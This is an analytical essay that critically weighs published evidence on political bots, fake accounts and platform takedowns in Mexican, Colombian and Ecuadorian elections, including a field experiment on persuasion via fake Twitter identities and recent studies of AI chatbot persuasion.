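The times of all an account's posts in a day would be more informative. An account that posts at even intervals through the night is probably automated, while one that posts 300 times over lunch may belong to a party employee. A paid employee with several fake accounts can still look exactly like a small botnet, and the difference hardly matters to a voter who mistakes the posts for public opinion.

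Two days before the vote, Oxford's Project on Computational Propaganda published *News and Political Information Consumption in Mexico* (Glowacki, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018). It found almost four times as much daily Twitter content about López Obrador as about any other candidate, and at least four times as much high-frequency posting. If his lead was about fourfold on both measures, frequent posters made up a similar share of the content about every candidate, so the second figure does not by itself suggest that he had far more bots than his rivals. The figures also covered all content about him, so attacks would count along with praise.

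Most of the political news shared on Twitter and Facebook came from professional outlets, especially established ones, so sites like Merlo's probably did not dominate the news Mexicans shared. This is weaker evidence about hashtags, because a post that only repeats a slogan contains no news link to classify.

### The search for Russian bots

In May 2018 The New York Times and CNN reported on the work of Manuel Cossío Ramos, a Mexican digital researcher who said he had found 4.8 million mentions of López Obrador from outside Mexico, two-thirds of them from Russia. CNN's Mexican service gave a total of 112 million, with 64 percent from Russia and 18 percent from Ukraine.

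DFRLab searched the same period, 10 April to 9 May, with a different tool. It found 96,900 mentions of "Lopez Obrador" and just over 217,000 of "LopezObrador" across social media, blogs and news sites. Together, these are less than a three-hundredth of the larger claim. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was among the top ten foreign sources for the candidate's name, and half of the mentions with a foreign location came from the United States. Cossío had also mentioned four hashtags, three of which had fewer than 25 posts each over a year.

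DFRLab acknowledged that Twitter might have removed a botnet between Cossío's search and its own. That could explain some missing posts, but it is a poor explanation for more than 100 million. Tools may also differ in what they count as a mention.

The analysts did find one botnet that appeared to be run from the Russian-speaking world. It reposted a message from Mexico's Green Party, which belonged to the coalition supporting Meade, so the Russian-language bots were helping one of López Obrador's opponents. The same accounts promoted a Japanese tourism mascot, a British rock journalist and steroids in Ukrainian pharmacies. DFRLab concluded that they were commercial bots and found no sign that the Russian state was behind them. Merlo said that Mexican agencies bought their accounts in Russia, which is another ordinary reason why Russian names might appear in a Mexican campaign.

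### #NarcoPresidente in the 2024 election

The dispute over bots in Mexico's next presidential race began after the American outlet ProPublica and the German broadcaster DW published reports on 30 and 31 January 2024 about alleged drug money in López Obrador's 2006 campaign. #NarcoPresidente and similar hashtags then spread on X. Claudia Sheinbaum was running to succeed him as Morena's candidate, against Xóchitl Gálvez, the candidate of an alliance of the PAN, the PRI and a smaller party. A hashtag about Sheinbaum, #NarcoCandidataSheinbaum, soon followed.

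Morena complained to the National Electoral Institute in February. According to El Universal's *Morena denuncia ante INE presunta campaña en redes contra AMLO* (2024), its representatives estimated that the opposition was spending a million dollars a week on the campaign. At Merlo's 2018 price, that would have bought 100 number-one hashtags a week. In a debate summarised in Radio Fórmula's *Mesa de debate / Voceros de candidatos presidenciales* (2024), Kenia López, speaking for the opposition, replied that the hashtag came from the people, not from bots. The spokeswoman for Jorge Álvarez Máynez, the third candidate, accused the PAN and the PRI of using bot farms against him too.

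The most detailed case for manipulation came from Julián Macías, a Spanish analyst whose study López Obrador presented at his press conference on 3 April. Macías counted about 30 million posts from 373,000 accounts over two months, as El Quintana Roo (2024) reported. That is 80 posts per account, or little more than one a day, which a real person who dislikes the president could easily write. The total per account is 40 times what DFRLab considered normal, but DFRLab's scans mostly covered a day or two rather than two months.

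Macías also relied on the shares of reposts (71 percent) and original posts (1.3 percent). For comparison, PUEDJS (2024), a research programme at Mexico's national university, collected posts on X about all three candidates and the vote during the morning of election day, 2 June 2024, and found that 71.1 percent were reposts and 5.1 percent were original posts. The share of reposts in the campaign against López Obrador was therefore ordinary. The low share of original posts was less ordinary, though it might reflect a slogan that people repeated without adding anything.

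Macías's best evidence was the spelling mistakes. More than 180,000 accounts had posted over four million messages with misspelt hashtags, including 1.1 million that misspelt Gálvez's first name in the same way. Macías thought the accounts were copying from a common source. They probably were, but reposting copies a mistake automatically, and prominent members of the opposition had used the misspelt hashtags themselves. Xóchitl is also hard to spell, and one of her hashtags appears in two spellings in PUEDJS's own report.

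The claim that the campaign was foreign is weaker. Prensa Latina's *Denounced artificial campaign on networks against president of Mexico* reported Macías's estimate that only 40 percent of the messages came from Mexico. López Obrador cited a study published by the newspaper Milenio that put Mexico's share at 42.9 percent, Argentina's at 29.4 and Spain's at 14.4. He joked, as El Quintana Roo reported, that bots were cheapest in Argentina. The locations could be false, and real Argentines may have joined in, as with the Argentine accounts in Ecuador's 2017 runoff.

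The totals also varied widely. Macías counted 20 million posts for #NarcoPresidenteAMLO and its variants. El Cronista cited Milenio's figure of more than 140 million "conversations", and *AMLO y el narco* (2024), a commentary from the Mexican security research group CASEDE, gave more than 170 million uses of the hashtag. These can't all be counts of the same thing, so dividing one source's posts by another's accounts would not give a reliable number of posts per account.

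According to CASEDE's commentary, bot farms may have manipulated part of the traffic, but a crowd in Mexico City's main square had also chanted "narcopresidente" that February. That seems the fairest reading, since people who will shout a slogan in the street will also repost it. Some of the accounts were probably fake, but none of the published figures shows how many.

By 12:30 on election day, Gálvez had received more mentions on X than Sheinbaum, who went on to win by more than 30 points. PUEDJS suggested that Gálvez was mentioned more because she had queued for much longer to vote and had given interviews afterwards.

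### The government's counts in 2025 and 2026

Since the election, most of the large bot counts have come from the government, which has an interest in presenting criticism as artificial. In March 2025, human remains and hundreds of personal belongings were found at a ranch in Teuchitlán, Jalisco, causing national outrage. The government's fact-checking office said that 147,200 "bot-type" accounts had made 1,366,530 hostile mentions within days, at a cost of 20 million pesos, according to Riviera Maya News. That is about nine mentions per account in less than a week, a rate that real users could also have reached during the outrage.

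On 12 August 2026, Luisa María Alcalde, the presidency's legal counsel, made a much bigger claim, that a network of 560,520 bot and troll accounts had amplified attacks on President Sheinbaum's government. *Disinformation Network Connects with Media, Politicians, and 560,000 'Bot' and 'Troll' Accounts* (Rodríguez, 2026) puts their output at about 22.7 million posts between 1 January and 8 August. That is about 40 posts per account over 220 days, or one every five and a half days. Some accounts may have posted far more often, but the average is what one would expect from occasional X users.

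Alcalde's main example of an attack account posted 36 times a day, below even the Oxford researchers' threshold of 50. She acknowledged that frequent posting does not by itself prove that an account is a bot, but maintained that the half-million accounts in the outer ring did not correspond to people.

*Luisa Alcalde acusa con listas presunta red digital contra la 4T* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026) reported that the analysis started from 98 chosen accounts and placed news organisations, commentators and opposition politicians in the inner layers of the network. Aristegui Noticias was on the list, though Alcalde did not accuse it of running bots. A search that starts from the government's critics will find accounts that repost them, whether or not real people run those accounts. Critics called the lists "fascist", and Sheinbaum denied that they were blacklists. When asked who was paying for the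 network, Alcalde said that was a matter for the electoral institute.

In September 2026, ahead of the 2027 election for the Chamber of Deputies, Sheinbaum called on the authorities to set rules for bots and digital propaganda in elections, according to Eje Central's *¿Quién mueve los bots en redes sociales?* (2026). A week later, Arellano's *Morena propone comisión contra bots e injerencia* (2026) reported that Sheinbaum's party, Morena, had proposed a commission on bots and interference. El Imparcial's *Rusia habría utilizado redes de bots durante la reforma judicial de 2024* (2026) reported journalist Marc Marginedas's allegation that Russia had used botnets to amplify political messages during Mexico's 2024 judicial reform. Cossío's millions of Russian mentions in 2018 are a good reason to withhold judgment on this allegation until other researchers can examine a list of the accounts.

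## The 2016 Colombian peace referendum and a field experiment on persuasion

There appears to be no published bot count, in Spanish or English, for either the Yes or the No campaign in Colombia's peace referendum of October 2016. The referendum still appears in lists of votes that bots supposedly influenced. In Mexico, by contrast, officials and analysts have published bot counts in the hundreds of thousands.

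Rofrío and colleagues, who ran DeBot in Ecuador, name several countries where political bots had been reported, then give Brexit, the Colombian referendum and the 2016 American election as examples of "the influence of social media". A hurried reader will assume that all three involved bots. The two works they cite for the claim are about Instagram and false news, and both concern the American election.

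Dajer makes a similarly general claim in *The Use of Social Media in Colombian Democratic Spaces*, which treats the referendum as one of three Colombian cases in which social media influenced democracy for better or worse. Such influence can come from a politician's own posts or a family's WhatsApp group as well as from bots.

Bots may well have been active in the referendum campaign. The Centro Democrático, which led the No campaign, had paid Andrés Sepúlveda's office for social media work in the 2014 presidential race, and the government supported the Yes campaign. The bot-detection tools DeBot and BotOrNot existed by 2016, so researchers could have counted bots at the time.

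Researchers did measure bots in a later referendum, Chile's 2020 vote on whether to write a new constitution. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022) describes small squads of bots working alongside ordinary accounts. Bots against a new constitution formed large communities, while those in favour were scattered among regular users. The side against, which had the larger bot communities, won only about 22 percent of the vote. The researchers thought they might have undercounted bots, since earlier reports had found more, but they also acknowledged skipping a step that might have exposed false positives.

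### Who posted about the agreement

Studies of the Colombian debate mostly examined what people wrote. Romero-Moreno and Arroyave Cabrera (2022), in *Tweets y polarización*, downloaded posts from 28 accounts of politicians and government bodies. They kept those about the peace process from 23 June to 24 November 2016, the day the government and the FARC signed a revised agreement, and labelled a random sample by hand as leaning towards Yes or No. Of the 1,658 relevant posts in the sample, 1,013 (61 percent) leaned towards No.

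They then trained a classifier on these labels. The better of two versions scored 0.756, presumably the share of posts it classified correctly, whereas labelling every post as No would have been right 61 percent of the time. The classifier also found more No posts than Yes posts, and the researchers inferred that the No side had a greater impact on public opinion. The post counts don't support that inference, because the researchers had chosen the 28 accounts themselves, and one of them, Álvaro Uribe's, supplied 1,095 posts. The number of posts also doesn't show how many people read them.

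A second search, by keyword, turned up the closest thing to a suspected bot in this research. Excluding reposts, the most active account was @ColombiaDerecha ("Colombia Right"), with 2,856 posts. It campaigned openly for No, used the name "National Restoration", quoted Ecclesiastes in its profile and was at the centre of the researchers' network diagrams. Over the whole study period, its output averages about 18 posts a day, which a committed person can easily manage. The researchers did not test whether the account was automated.

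Removing the reposts made sense for a study of language, but it means the Colombian study could have missed a large amplification campaign for either side. In Ecuador and Mexico, the accounts that looked most like bots mainly reposted other people's messages.

A communications agency, MileniumGroup, found the opposite balance between the campaigns. In September 2016 it announced that Yes led No by two to one in social media conversations, according to the Colombian news site El Palpitar (2016). The agency said that support for Yes had grown between 24 August, when the negotiators concluded the agreement in Havana, and the announcement of a ceasefire on 28 August. Those were unusually good days for the Yes campaign. Both results can be right, since many people may have celebrated the ceasefire while a few opposition politicians posted against the agreement all summer. But if Yes really led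 by two to one, the volume of conversation was a poor predictor of the vote.

Serrano (2020), in *Les allusions au conflit armé dans les discours de campagne sur Twitter*, analysed 1,307 campaign posts on Twitter and found that the No side attacked the FARC while the Yes side mostly announced events. Cárdenas Ruiz studied Facebook videos by twenty political leaders from the two camps. These leaders used their own names and could reach a large audience without fake accounts.

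### Juan Carlos Vélez and the angry voters

Juan Carlos Vélez, the former senator who managed the No campaign for the Centro Democrático, gave the best-known account of it. Days after the vote, he told the newspaper La República that the campaign had deliberately stirred up indignation and avoided explaining the agreement. Colombia Reports' *Colombia’s opposition admits to purposely distorting reality to sink peace process* (2016) reported that Uribe was furious with him.

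Vélez said the campaign wanted people to go out and vote angry, and that it tailored its message to each audience. According to Romero-Moreno and Arroyave Cabrera, radio stations with middle- and upper-class listeners carried messages about impunity, seats in Congress for former guerrillas and a tax reform. On stations with poorer listeners, the campaign focused on the subsidies that demobilised guerrillas would receive.

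So the tailoring that Vélez described took place on the radio. A campaign can do this by buying airtime on different stations, without software or profiles of individual voters. In the same interview, Vélez also boasted that users had shared a picture from his Facebook page 130,000 times. It showed President Santos with the FARC's leader, and Vélez had posted it asking why guerrillas should get money when the country was broke. Some of those shares could have come from fake accounts, but Vélez described people passing on a picture that a local councillor had given him.

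Tailored messages can also be true. The agreement did guarantee the FARC's future party seats in Congress, and it provided payments for former fighters. A misleading campaign can exaggerate such terms or leave out why the negotiators agreed to them, and hired people, volunteers or bots can all spread its messages. Romero-Moreno and Arroyave Cabrera's conclusion that Twitter carried misleading messages is about the content, not whether software posted it.

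Vélez was well placed to know what the campaign had done, and most of what he said embarrassed his own side. But he had a reason to exaggerate, because he was claiming credit for a victory that few had expected. He soon resigned and apologised. El Palpitar (2016) quoted him as saying that he had not been rigorous and had not considered the effect of his words. He now called the campaign "austere and transparent". He had earlier told La República that it had raised at least 1,300 million pesos (about $440,000) from private companies.

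The Ardila Lülle group, one of the companies Vélez had named as donors, denied giving money. It said it had only allowed the No campaign extra time to pay for advertisements on its channels, as it had done for several Yes committees (El Palpitar, 2016). The group's statement casts doubt on Vélez's list of donors but supports his account that the campaign used broadcast advertising.

### The complaint to the Council of State

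Supporters of Yes challenged the No campaign's social media publicity before the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court. In *Paz 2.0 y cibersociedad polarizada en la Colombia posplebiscito*, Wilches Tinjacá, Guerrero Sierra and Hernández Pérez (2024) write that the court initially agreed with the Yes supporters and used the expression "psychological violence". The document they cite is an order admitting the case, which opens the proceedings but does not settle whether the campaign deceived voters.

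Wilches Tinjacá and colleagues criticise the court for relying largely on social media messages without comparing them with the Yes campaign's, and for not defining "psychological violence". The first criticism is reasonable if the question is which campaign misled people more, but weaker if the question is only whether the No campaign broke the rules, because misconduct by one side does not excuse it by the other. Either way, the complaint was about what the messages said, which a court can judge without knowing whether software posted them.

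They also noticed that two popular explanations of the result are in tension. In the ten days after the vote, press commentators blamed the No campaign for manipulating social media users, but also said that the Yes side had more followers and initiatives on the same platforms. Together, these claims make it harder to believe that No won by flooding the networks, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since a smaller campaign can be more persuasive.

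Wilches Tinjacá and colleagues put more weight on the government's erratic communication and the Yes campaign's technical language, while the No campaign's leaders could use themes they had been repeating for years. One book that Wilches Tinjacá and colleagues discuss traces six of these themes, including "Santos is handing Colombia to the FARC", to the period from September 2011 to August 2016. In August 2016, 66 percent of Colombians disapproved of Santos's performance, and voters who disliked both him and the FARC had reasons to vote No without the influence of bots.

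### Messages from a general, a scientist and a priest

During the campaign, Gallego, Martínez and two colleagues tested whether strangers on Twitter could change how people talked about the agreement. For *Tweeting for Peace* (2017), they sent public messages in favour of the agreement from accounts with invented identities and compared the recipients' later posts with those of people who got no message.

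From March 2016, the researchers used a program to search Twitter every hour for more than 30 terms related to the peace process, such as "Timochenko" (the FARC leader's alias) and "proceso de paz". By October, it had collected about a million posts. The researchers then identified users in Colombia who had posted often about the subject from July to September and did not have too many followers, and drew a random sample of 4,500 of them.

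A classifier sorted these users into supporters and opponents of the agreement. Within each camp, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of seven groups of about 640. Six groups received a message, and the seventh was a control group that received none. Randomising within each camp prevented any group from having unusually many opponents by chance.

The accounts presented themselves as a general, a scientist or a priest. The researchers expected Colombians to associate the priest with conservative values and the scientist with liberal ones, with the general in between. A Gallup poll had found that 71 percent of Colombians viewed the armed forces favourably and 60 percent the Catholic Church, compared with 14 percent for political parties.

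Each identity was paired with two messages, which gives the six treatments. The conservative message called the agreement a victory for Colombians and the will of God, and promised prosperity for the homeland. The liberal message cited 260,000 deaths and five million missing, said that the poor suffered most and added that "we can stop this". The researchers described their messages as factual, but the claim about God's will is not a factual one. The five million were probably displaced people, since the number of missing Colombians is far lower.

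Both messages supported the agreement. Adding messages against it would have required a larger sample, and the researchers, who favoured the agreement, also wanted to limit the deception to the senders' identities. Ethics boards at New York University and the Universidad del Rosario approved the study. About 3,860 people received a message. Even if all of them had switched from No to Yes, No's winning margin of more than 50,000 votes would have shrunk by only about 7,700.

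Gallego and colleagues call their accounts "bots" and say that they controlled them. They describe rotating through the accounts to send the messages but do not describe any software for doing so. A script would have saved a lot of work, but a person could also have pasted in the same two texts. The accounts were certainly fake, but as described, they did not automatically pick targets, write new messages or answer replies. The experiment is therefore better understood as a test of fake identities than of automation.

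### Replies on the first day

Only 158 people, about 4 percent of those who received a message, replied. The researchers coded each reply as positive or negative and counted likes and reposts as positive reactions. For each identity, they then compared reactions to the liberal and conservative messages.

The general got more positive reactions with the liberal message than with the conservative one. The scientist's liberal message drew fewer positive reactions and more negative ones than the conservative one. Both did better with the message people might not expect from them. The priest's two messages did equally well overall, though conservatives preferred the conservative one.

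These differences were small, at most a few percentage points, and the researchers made many comparisons. Three identities, three types of reaction and four sets of subjects (everyone, liberals, moderates and conservatives) give 36 estimates. Even if the choice of message made no difference, one or two of the 36 would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 percent level. These results are therefore only weak evidence for the plausible idea that a general is more convincing when he talks about the suffering of the poor.

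### What people posted over the next week

The main outcome was the number of posts each person wrote for and against the agreement from the second to the seventh day. The researchers left out the first day because it contained so many direct reactions. They found 70,000 relevant posts by searching for fixed phrases and hashtags, then trained a classifier on 2,000 posts they had labelled by hand. The classifier was right about 77 percent of the time.

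They estimated each person's political position from the politicians that person followed, assuming that people tend to follow those who think like them. This worked for 3,516 of the 4,500 subjects. They classed the leftmost quarter as liberals, the rightmost quarter as conservatives and the remaining half as moderates.

Some people post a hundred times as often as others, so the researchers used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary this much. It took account of how often each person had posted about the peace process before. The results are incidence ratios, which compare a treated group's rate of posting with the control group's:

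incidence ratio = e^(a + b × ideology)

Ideology is coded as 0 for liberals, 1 for moderates and 2 for conservatives. The number a is the effect of a treatment on liberals, and b is the change in that effect with each step to the right. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Among moderates, the liberal message from the priest had a ratio of 1.3, meaning that recipients wrote 13 favourable posts for every 10 by comparable people in the control group.

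Liberals generally posted more in favour of the agreement after receiving a message. Among moderates, all six estimates were above 1, but only two were statistically significant, those for the priest with the liberal message and the general with the conservative one. The same two treatments had no effect on conservatives. The other four seemed to make conservatives post less in favour of the agreement, and for the scientist with the liberal message that drop was significant. (In their conclusions, the researchers attribute it to the scientist's conservative message instead, apparently by mistake.)

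The formula requires the effect to change by the same factor from liberals to moderates as from moderates to conservatives. If the priest's ratio was 1.3 for moderates and about 1 for conservatives, the formula makes it about 1.7 for liberals, even if a separate analysis of the liberals' posts would have given a different figure. The general pattern, that the messages worked best on people who already agreed with them, is more reliable than the exact size of the effect on any one group.

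Posts against the agreement changed little. Of 18 estimates, one for each treatment in each ideological group, only one was a significant increase, about what chance would produce. Most of the 18 were still slightly above 1, even for liberals, which surprised the researchers. The classifier's errors may explain this. If a message leads someone to write ten more favourable posts, a classifier that is right 77 percent of the time will count about two of them as hostile.

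Gallego, Martínez and colleagues (2019) published the final version of *Tweeting for peace* in *Electoral Studies*. They reported little evidence that any message had changed people's attitudes, but significantly more "public deliberation" among liberals. That term is too generous, because it refers to an increase in posts, which might be careful arguments or slogans.

### From a single message to a bot campaign

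Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the hashtag studies provide. Puyosa found activists and bots posting together in Ecuador but could not tell whether the bots had encouraged the activists or joined them. In Colombia, the groups differed only in the message they received, so the message is the likely cause of the additional posts. A stranger with a false identity can therefore get sympathetic users to post more.

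The subjects were also the people least likely to change their minds, because they had been posting about the agreement for months and many had already taken a side in public. Undecided voters might have been easier to persuade, but they rarely post about politics, so hardly any can have been in the sample. With about 500 scored subjects in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect, and the referendum was so close that a small effect could have changed the result.

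The researchers also did not ask anyone how they had voted. A person may change their mind without posting about it, or post more and then not vote. More than 60 percent of eligible Colombians did not vote. The increase in posts among liberals is interesting because, when turnout is this low, a campaign can win by getting more of its own supporters to the polls. Vélez said he wanted to use anger to do this. But writing two more posts in a week takes much less effort than going to vote.

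The botnets reported in Ecuador and Mexico relied on repetition, whereas each of Gallego and colleagues' subjects received one polite message addressed to them by name. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a trending hashtag changes how popular a candidate seems, or whether harassment drives critics off the platform. Testing the effect of trending topics would require showing a hashtag on the trending list to some users, chosen at random, and not to others, which only the platform could easily do.

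### Conversations with AI models

Newer experiments have found clearer signs of persuasion, but they used a very different method. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Participants rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

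In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards her. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about ten points. Most voters who moved still preferred their original candidate, so a four-point shift on this scale does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides. The researchers also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which, like Colombia's referendum, was a vote on a single question. The models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it wrong.

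Conversation seems to make persuasion more effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. In one comparison, a conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A model in conversation can find out what someone objects to and respond to it, while the Colombian general had one or two sentences for everybody.

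Attention is probably just as important. The participants in these studies had agreed to take part and spent several minutes on a single political question. On Twitter, the message from the general or the priest appeared among dozens of others, and 96 percent of recipients did not reply. An operator who connected a language model to the same accounts in 2026 could hold a conversation with the 4 percent who did, but would still have to get the others to reply.

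## Networks removed by Twitter and Facebook

Twitter and Facebook could see who had logged in to an account, which none of the researchers who studied hashtags in Ecuador, Colombia or Mexico could do. A platform records the internet address and device behind each login, so it may notice that 50 apparent strangers share one office connection. It can also see who pays for advertisements and in what currency. DiResta, who used to analyse removed networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that such signals can show where a network operates without establishing who directs it or whether it has had any effect.

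From October 2018 Twitter published the posts of networks that it linked to states and political parties. Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* reports that the archive held 37 datasets and more than 200 million posts by December 2021. Facebook published only the number of accounts and followers, the total spent on advertising, a few sample posts and often the name of a firm or party. It also gave selected researchers part of a network to examine. Outsiders could check what the accounts had posted, but the login data stayed private, so they had to take the companies' word for who was behind the accounts.

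The numbers of accounts removed are not counts of social bots. In 2020 Facebook defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate "where fake accounts are central to the operation", and people can run such operations without automation. In domestic cases, Facebook also removed the real accounts of people who had taken part and included them in its totals.

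### The accounts tied to Alianza País

On 20 September 2019 Twitter announced that earlier that summer it had removed 1,019 accounts tied to Ecuador's governing party, Alianza País. Its statement, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Twitter bans more psyops accounts* (2019), described the accounts as largely fake and listed hashtag manipulation and spam reposts as their main tactics. In the same statement Twitter wrote that Spain's Partido Popular had "operated" 265 accounts, but it described the Ecuadorian accounts only as "tied to" Alianza País, so they could have been run by a party office, a ministry or a hired agency.

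*Ecuador*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's profile of the dataset, reports that the network produced 310,519 posts, 92 percent of them reposts. Only 785 of the accounts were active. Primicias gives a total of 700,241 posts between 2010 and 2019. Neither source explains the difference, but both found that the accounts mainly reposted the government's communications department, President Lenín Moreno and the presidency.

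The Associated Press (2019) nevertheless reported that, according to Twitter, the accounts were "aimed at undermining" Moreno, but the data contradict this. The accounts' most common hashtag was #ElGobiernoDeTodos ("the government of all"), a government slogan they used 14,623 times, followed by #AgendaGubernamental ("government agenda") with 7,718 uses. Several profiles declared support for Moreno. The accounts also made hundreds of thousands of plain reposts, which add no comment and so are unlikely to have been meant as attacks on him.

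The mistake is understandable because Twitter's statement said the accounts had spread content "about" Moreno's administration, focusing on freedom of speech and government censorship, which sounds like criticism. Moreno had also fallen out with his predecessor, Rafael Correa, and the Associated Press noted that Correa's wing of their party, Alianza País, had become critical of the president. But Moreno's wing had kept control of the party, and Correa had left it in early 2018. Most of the accounts were created in 2018 and 2019, so they were not left over from when the two men were allies.

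Some evidence suggests that people ran the accounts. The network posted more on business days, and 76 percent of its posts appeared between 8 am and 6 pm. Office hours alone are weak evidence, as with the accounts that DeBot flagged in 2017, but most of the posts came through TweetDeck, a dashboard that people use to manage several accounts. Even if the network had produced all of ASPI's 310,519 posts in the 18 months from January 2018, it would have averaged about one a minute over a ten-hour day, which a few employees could have handled.

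The accounts clearly worked together, whoever ran them. The network reposted one message from the communications department 432 times, so about two in five of the removed accounts must have promoted it.

Most of the network's accounts had fewer than ten followers, so their reposts raised a government message's repost count without showing it to many new readers. Three of the most shared links led to well-made videos about Moreno's programmes and state visits. By June 2021, none of the videos had more than 300 views, fewer than the number of accounts in the network. At least three other frequently shared links advertised online shops, which suggests that some of the accounts were also used for commercial work.

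Some of the accounts had thousands of followers. One belonged to Antonio Ricaurte, a former candidate for mayor of Quito, and had 9,277 followers. Another, @LaHisteriaEc, imitated the news outlet La Historia and had 20,369. Its name means "the hysteria", which suggests a parody, and readers who understood the joke would not have mistaken it for the real outlet.

### Estraterra's news pages

On 8 July 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed a network that it linked to Estraterra, a public relations firm, and to political consultants and former government employees in Ecuador. Facebook's *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) lists 38 Facebook accounts, 76 pages and 55 Instagram accounts, slightly fewer than the company first announced. Estraterra was registered in Ecuador and had a co-founder in Vancouver, though Facebook described the firm as Canadian.

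Many of the pages posed as independent news outlets or fact-checkers. DFRLab's *Facebook takes down inauthentic assets targeting multiple Latin American elections* examined the part of the network that Facebook shared and found pages that had operated almost exclusively during presidential campaigns in Ecuador and Chile in 2017, Venezuela in 2018, and Argentina and Uruguay in 2019. Many promoted a left-wing candidate and stopped posting right after the vote.

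In Ecuador's 2017 race, pages in this network promoted Moreno and attacked Guillermo Lasso while both camps pushed attack hashtags on Twitter. One page was called GiLasso Enemigo del Pueblo ("GiLasso, enemy of the people"). DFRLab thought the posts resembled ordinary attack advertisements and found no obvious disinformation. After Correa and Moreno fell out, the network turned against Moreno. DFRLab wrote that the network closely resembled the Alianza País accounts on Twitter, which it associated with Correa, but by 2019 the two networks were on opposite sides.

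The page calling Lasso an enemy of the people dates from January 2016, but Estraterra's founding document is from 19 July 2017, more than three months after Ecuador's runoff. The firm therefore cannot have run the page during the campaign, at least not as a registered company, though its founders or their associates may have. One co-founder had been an adviser in Correa's public administration secretariat, and his Facebook account had more friends within the network than any other that DFRLab could examine.

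DFRLab's best evidence that the pages were under joint control came from outside Facebook. DFRLab connected the pages to at least 33 websites, some of which shared a Google Analytics code or an advertising revenue account. Several of the sites were registered within seconds of one another. On Instagram, two supposedly separate news outlets published the same caption seven minutes apart, one of them with a photograph that the caption did not describe.

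Very little of this required bots. Judging by DFRLab's totals, the pages in its sample averaged about ten posts a month each, so one employee could easily have written the posts for many pages. The operators used duplicate accounts under their own names, stolen photographs (including two of the footballer Lionel Messi) and at least one computer-generated face, which are signs of false identities rather than automation. Facebook said its "automated systems" had already caught some of the accounts, but this refers to its own detection software.

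Estraterra's network also spent about $1.38 million on advertising, according to *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, a database compiled from Facebook's removal reports. DFRLab had found only two pages that paid for advertisements in Facebook's political category, one of which ran about 32 of them. The findings are compatible because DFRLab saw only part of the network and pages can advertise outside that category. Nobody outside Facebook could have worked out the total from public records.

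On Twitter the network used human volunteers. An Instagram account for Correa's supporters, @correistas, asked its followers to post #NoSeMetanConCorrea ("don't mess with Correa") on 11 June 2018, and the hashtag trended that day with 38,483 mentions. The most active tenth of the accounts produced nearly 70 percent of the mentions. DFRLab considered this a sign of coordination by a small group, but on many subjects a few enthusiasts write most of the posts. The Instagram request is much clearer evidence that someone organised the hashtag.

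### CLS Strategies and the criticism of Morena

On 31 August 2020, Facebook removed a network run by another consultancy, the Washington communications firm CLS Strategies. The firm had used fake accounts to run pages that posed as news organisations, civic groups and fan pages for politicians. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) states that the network focused mainly on Venezuela and also on Mexico and Bolivia. The network supported Venezuela's opposition and Bolivia's interim government and criticised Mexico's governing party, Morena.

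The report's summary lists 55 Facebook accounts, 42 pages and 36 Instagram accounts, but its detailed entry lists 26, 46 and 36. On 18 September Facebook (2020) revised the figures to 46, 41 and 24. The company had trouble giving a final total even though it had removed the accounts itself and the numbers were small compared with the hundreds of thousands in some Mexican bot counts.

The network had spent about $3.6 million on Facebook advertisements, mostly in US dollars. That is six times the budget Andrés Sepúlveda claimed for his work on Mexico's 2012 election, although the spending covered three countries and Facebook did not say how much went to each. About 509,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages. With that much advertising, the operators did not need bots to make a message visible, and the fake accounts mainly hid who was running the pages.

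Almost nothing is public about the Mexican part of the network. Facebook's sample posts concerned Bolivia and Venezuela, as did the analysis in Stanford Internet Observatory's *A US PR Firm Steps Into Contested Elections*. That analysis found that six of the removed profiles matched the names and photographs of CLS employees and appeared to be their real accounts, and that the firm had a disclosed contract with the Bolivian government. No comparable document identifies a client for the posts against Morena, and CLS may have had no paying client for them.

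CLS did not answer questions about the fake accounts. It said in a statement, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Has Removed Fake Accounts From A Washington PR Firm*, that it had long worked abroad "to promote free and open elections" and took the platforms' policies seriously.

Facebook did not mention automated posting when it described either consultancy. In its August report, however, it said that a Pakistani network had used a browser extension to file complaints against other users automatically. The company was therefore willing to report such tools when it found them, so people likely ran most of the Estraterra and CLS accounts.

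### Mexico's 2021 elections

Before and after Mexico's elections of June 2021, Facebook removed a series of smaller networks that had worked on local and state races. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* lists five with a named state:

| State | Linked to | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Yucatán | The politician Julián Zacarías and the firm Sombrero Blanco | $515,000 |
| Campeche | Worgcorp, a political strategy firm | $315,000 |
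| Nayarit and Sinaloa | The firms Global Consultoria and Pro Publicity | $128,000 |
| San Luis Potosí | The campaign of Ricardo Gallardo | $26,000 |
| San Luis Potosí | The campaigns of Xavier Nava and Octavio Pedroza | $7,000 |

In San Luis Potosí, networks supported rival candidates for governor. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook assets supported Mexican governor's successful election campaign* (2021) describes how its analysts found pages promoting Gallardo while investigating the network for Nava and Pedroza. Gallardo won by about 5 percent. His network had spent more on advertisements, but $26,000 is a small sum for a state campaign. In another case, DFRLab's *Inauthentic assets focused on domestic audiences promoted a Quintana Roo political candidate* reports that only about 15,000 accounts followed the removed pages.

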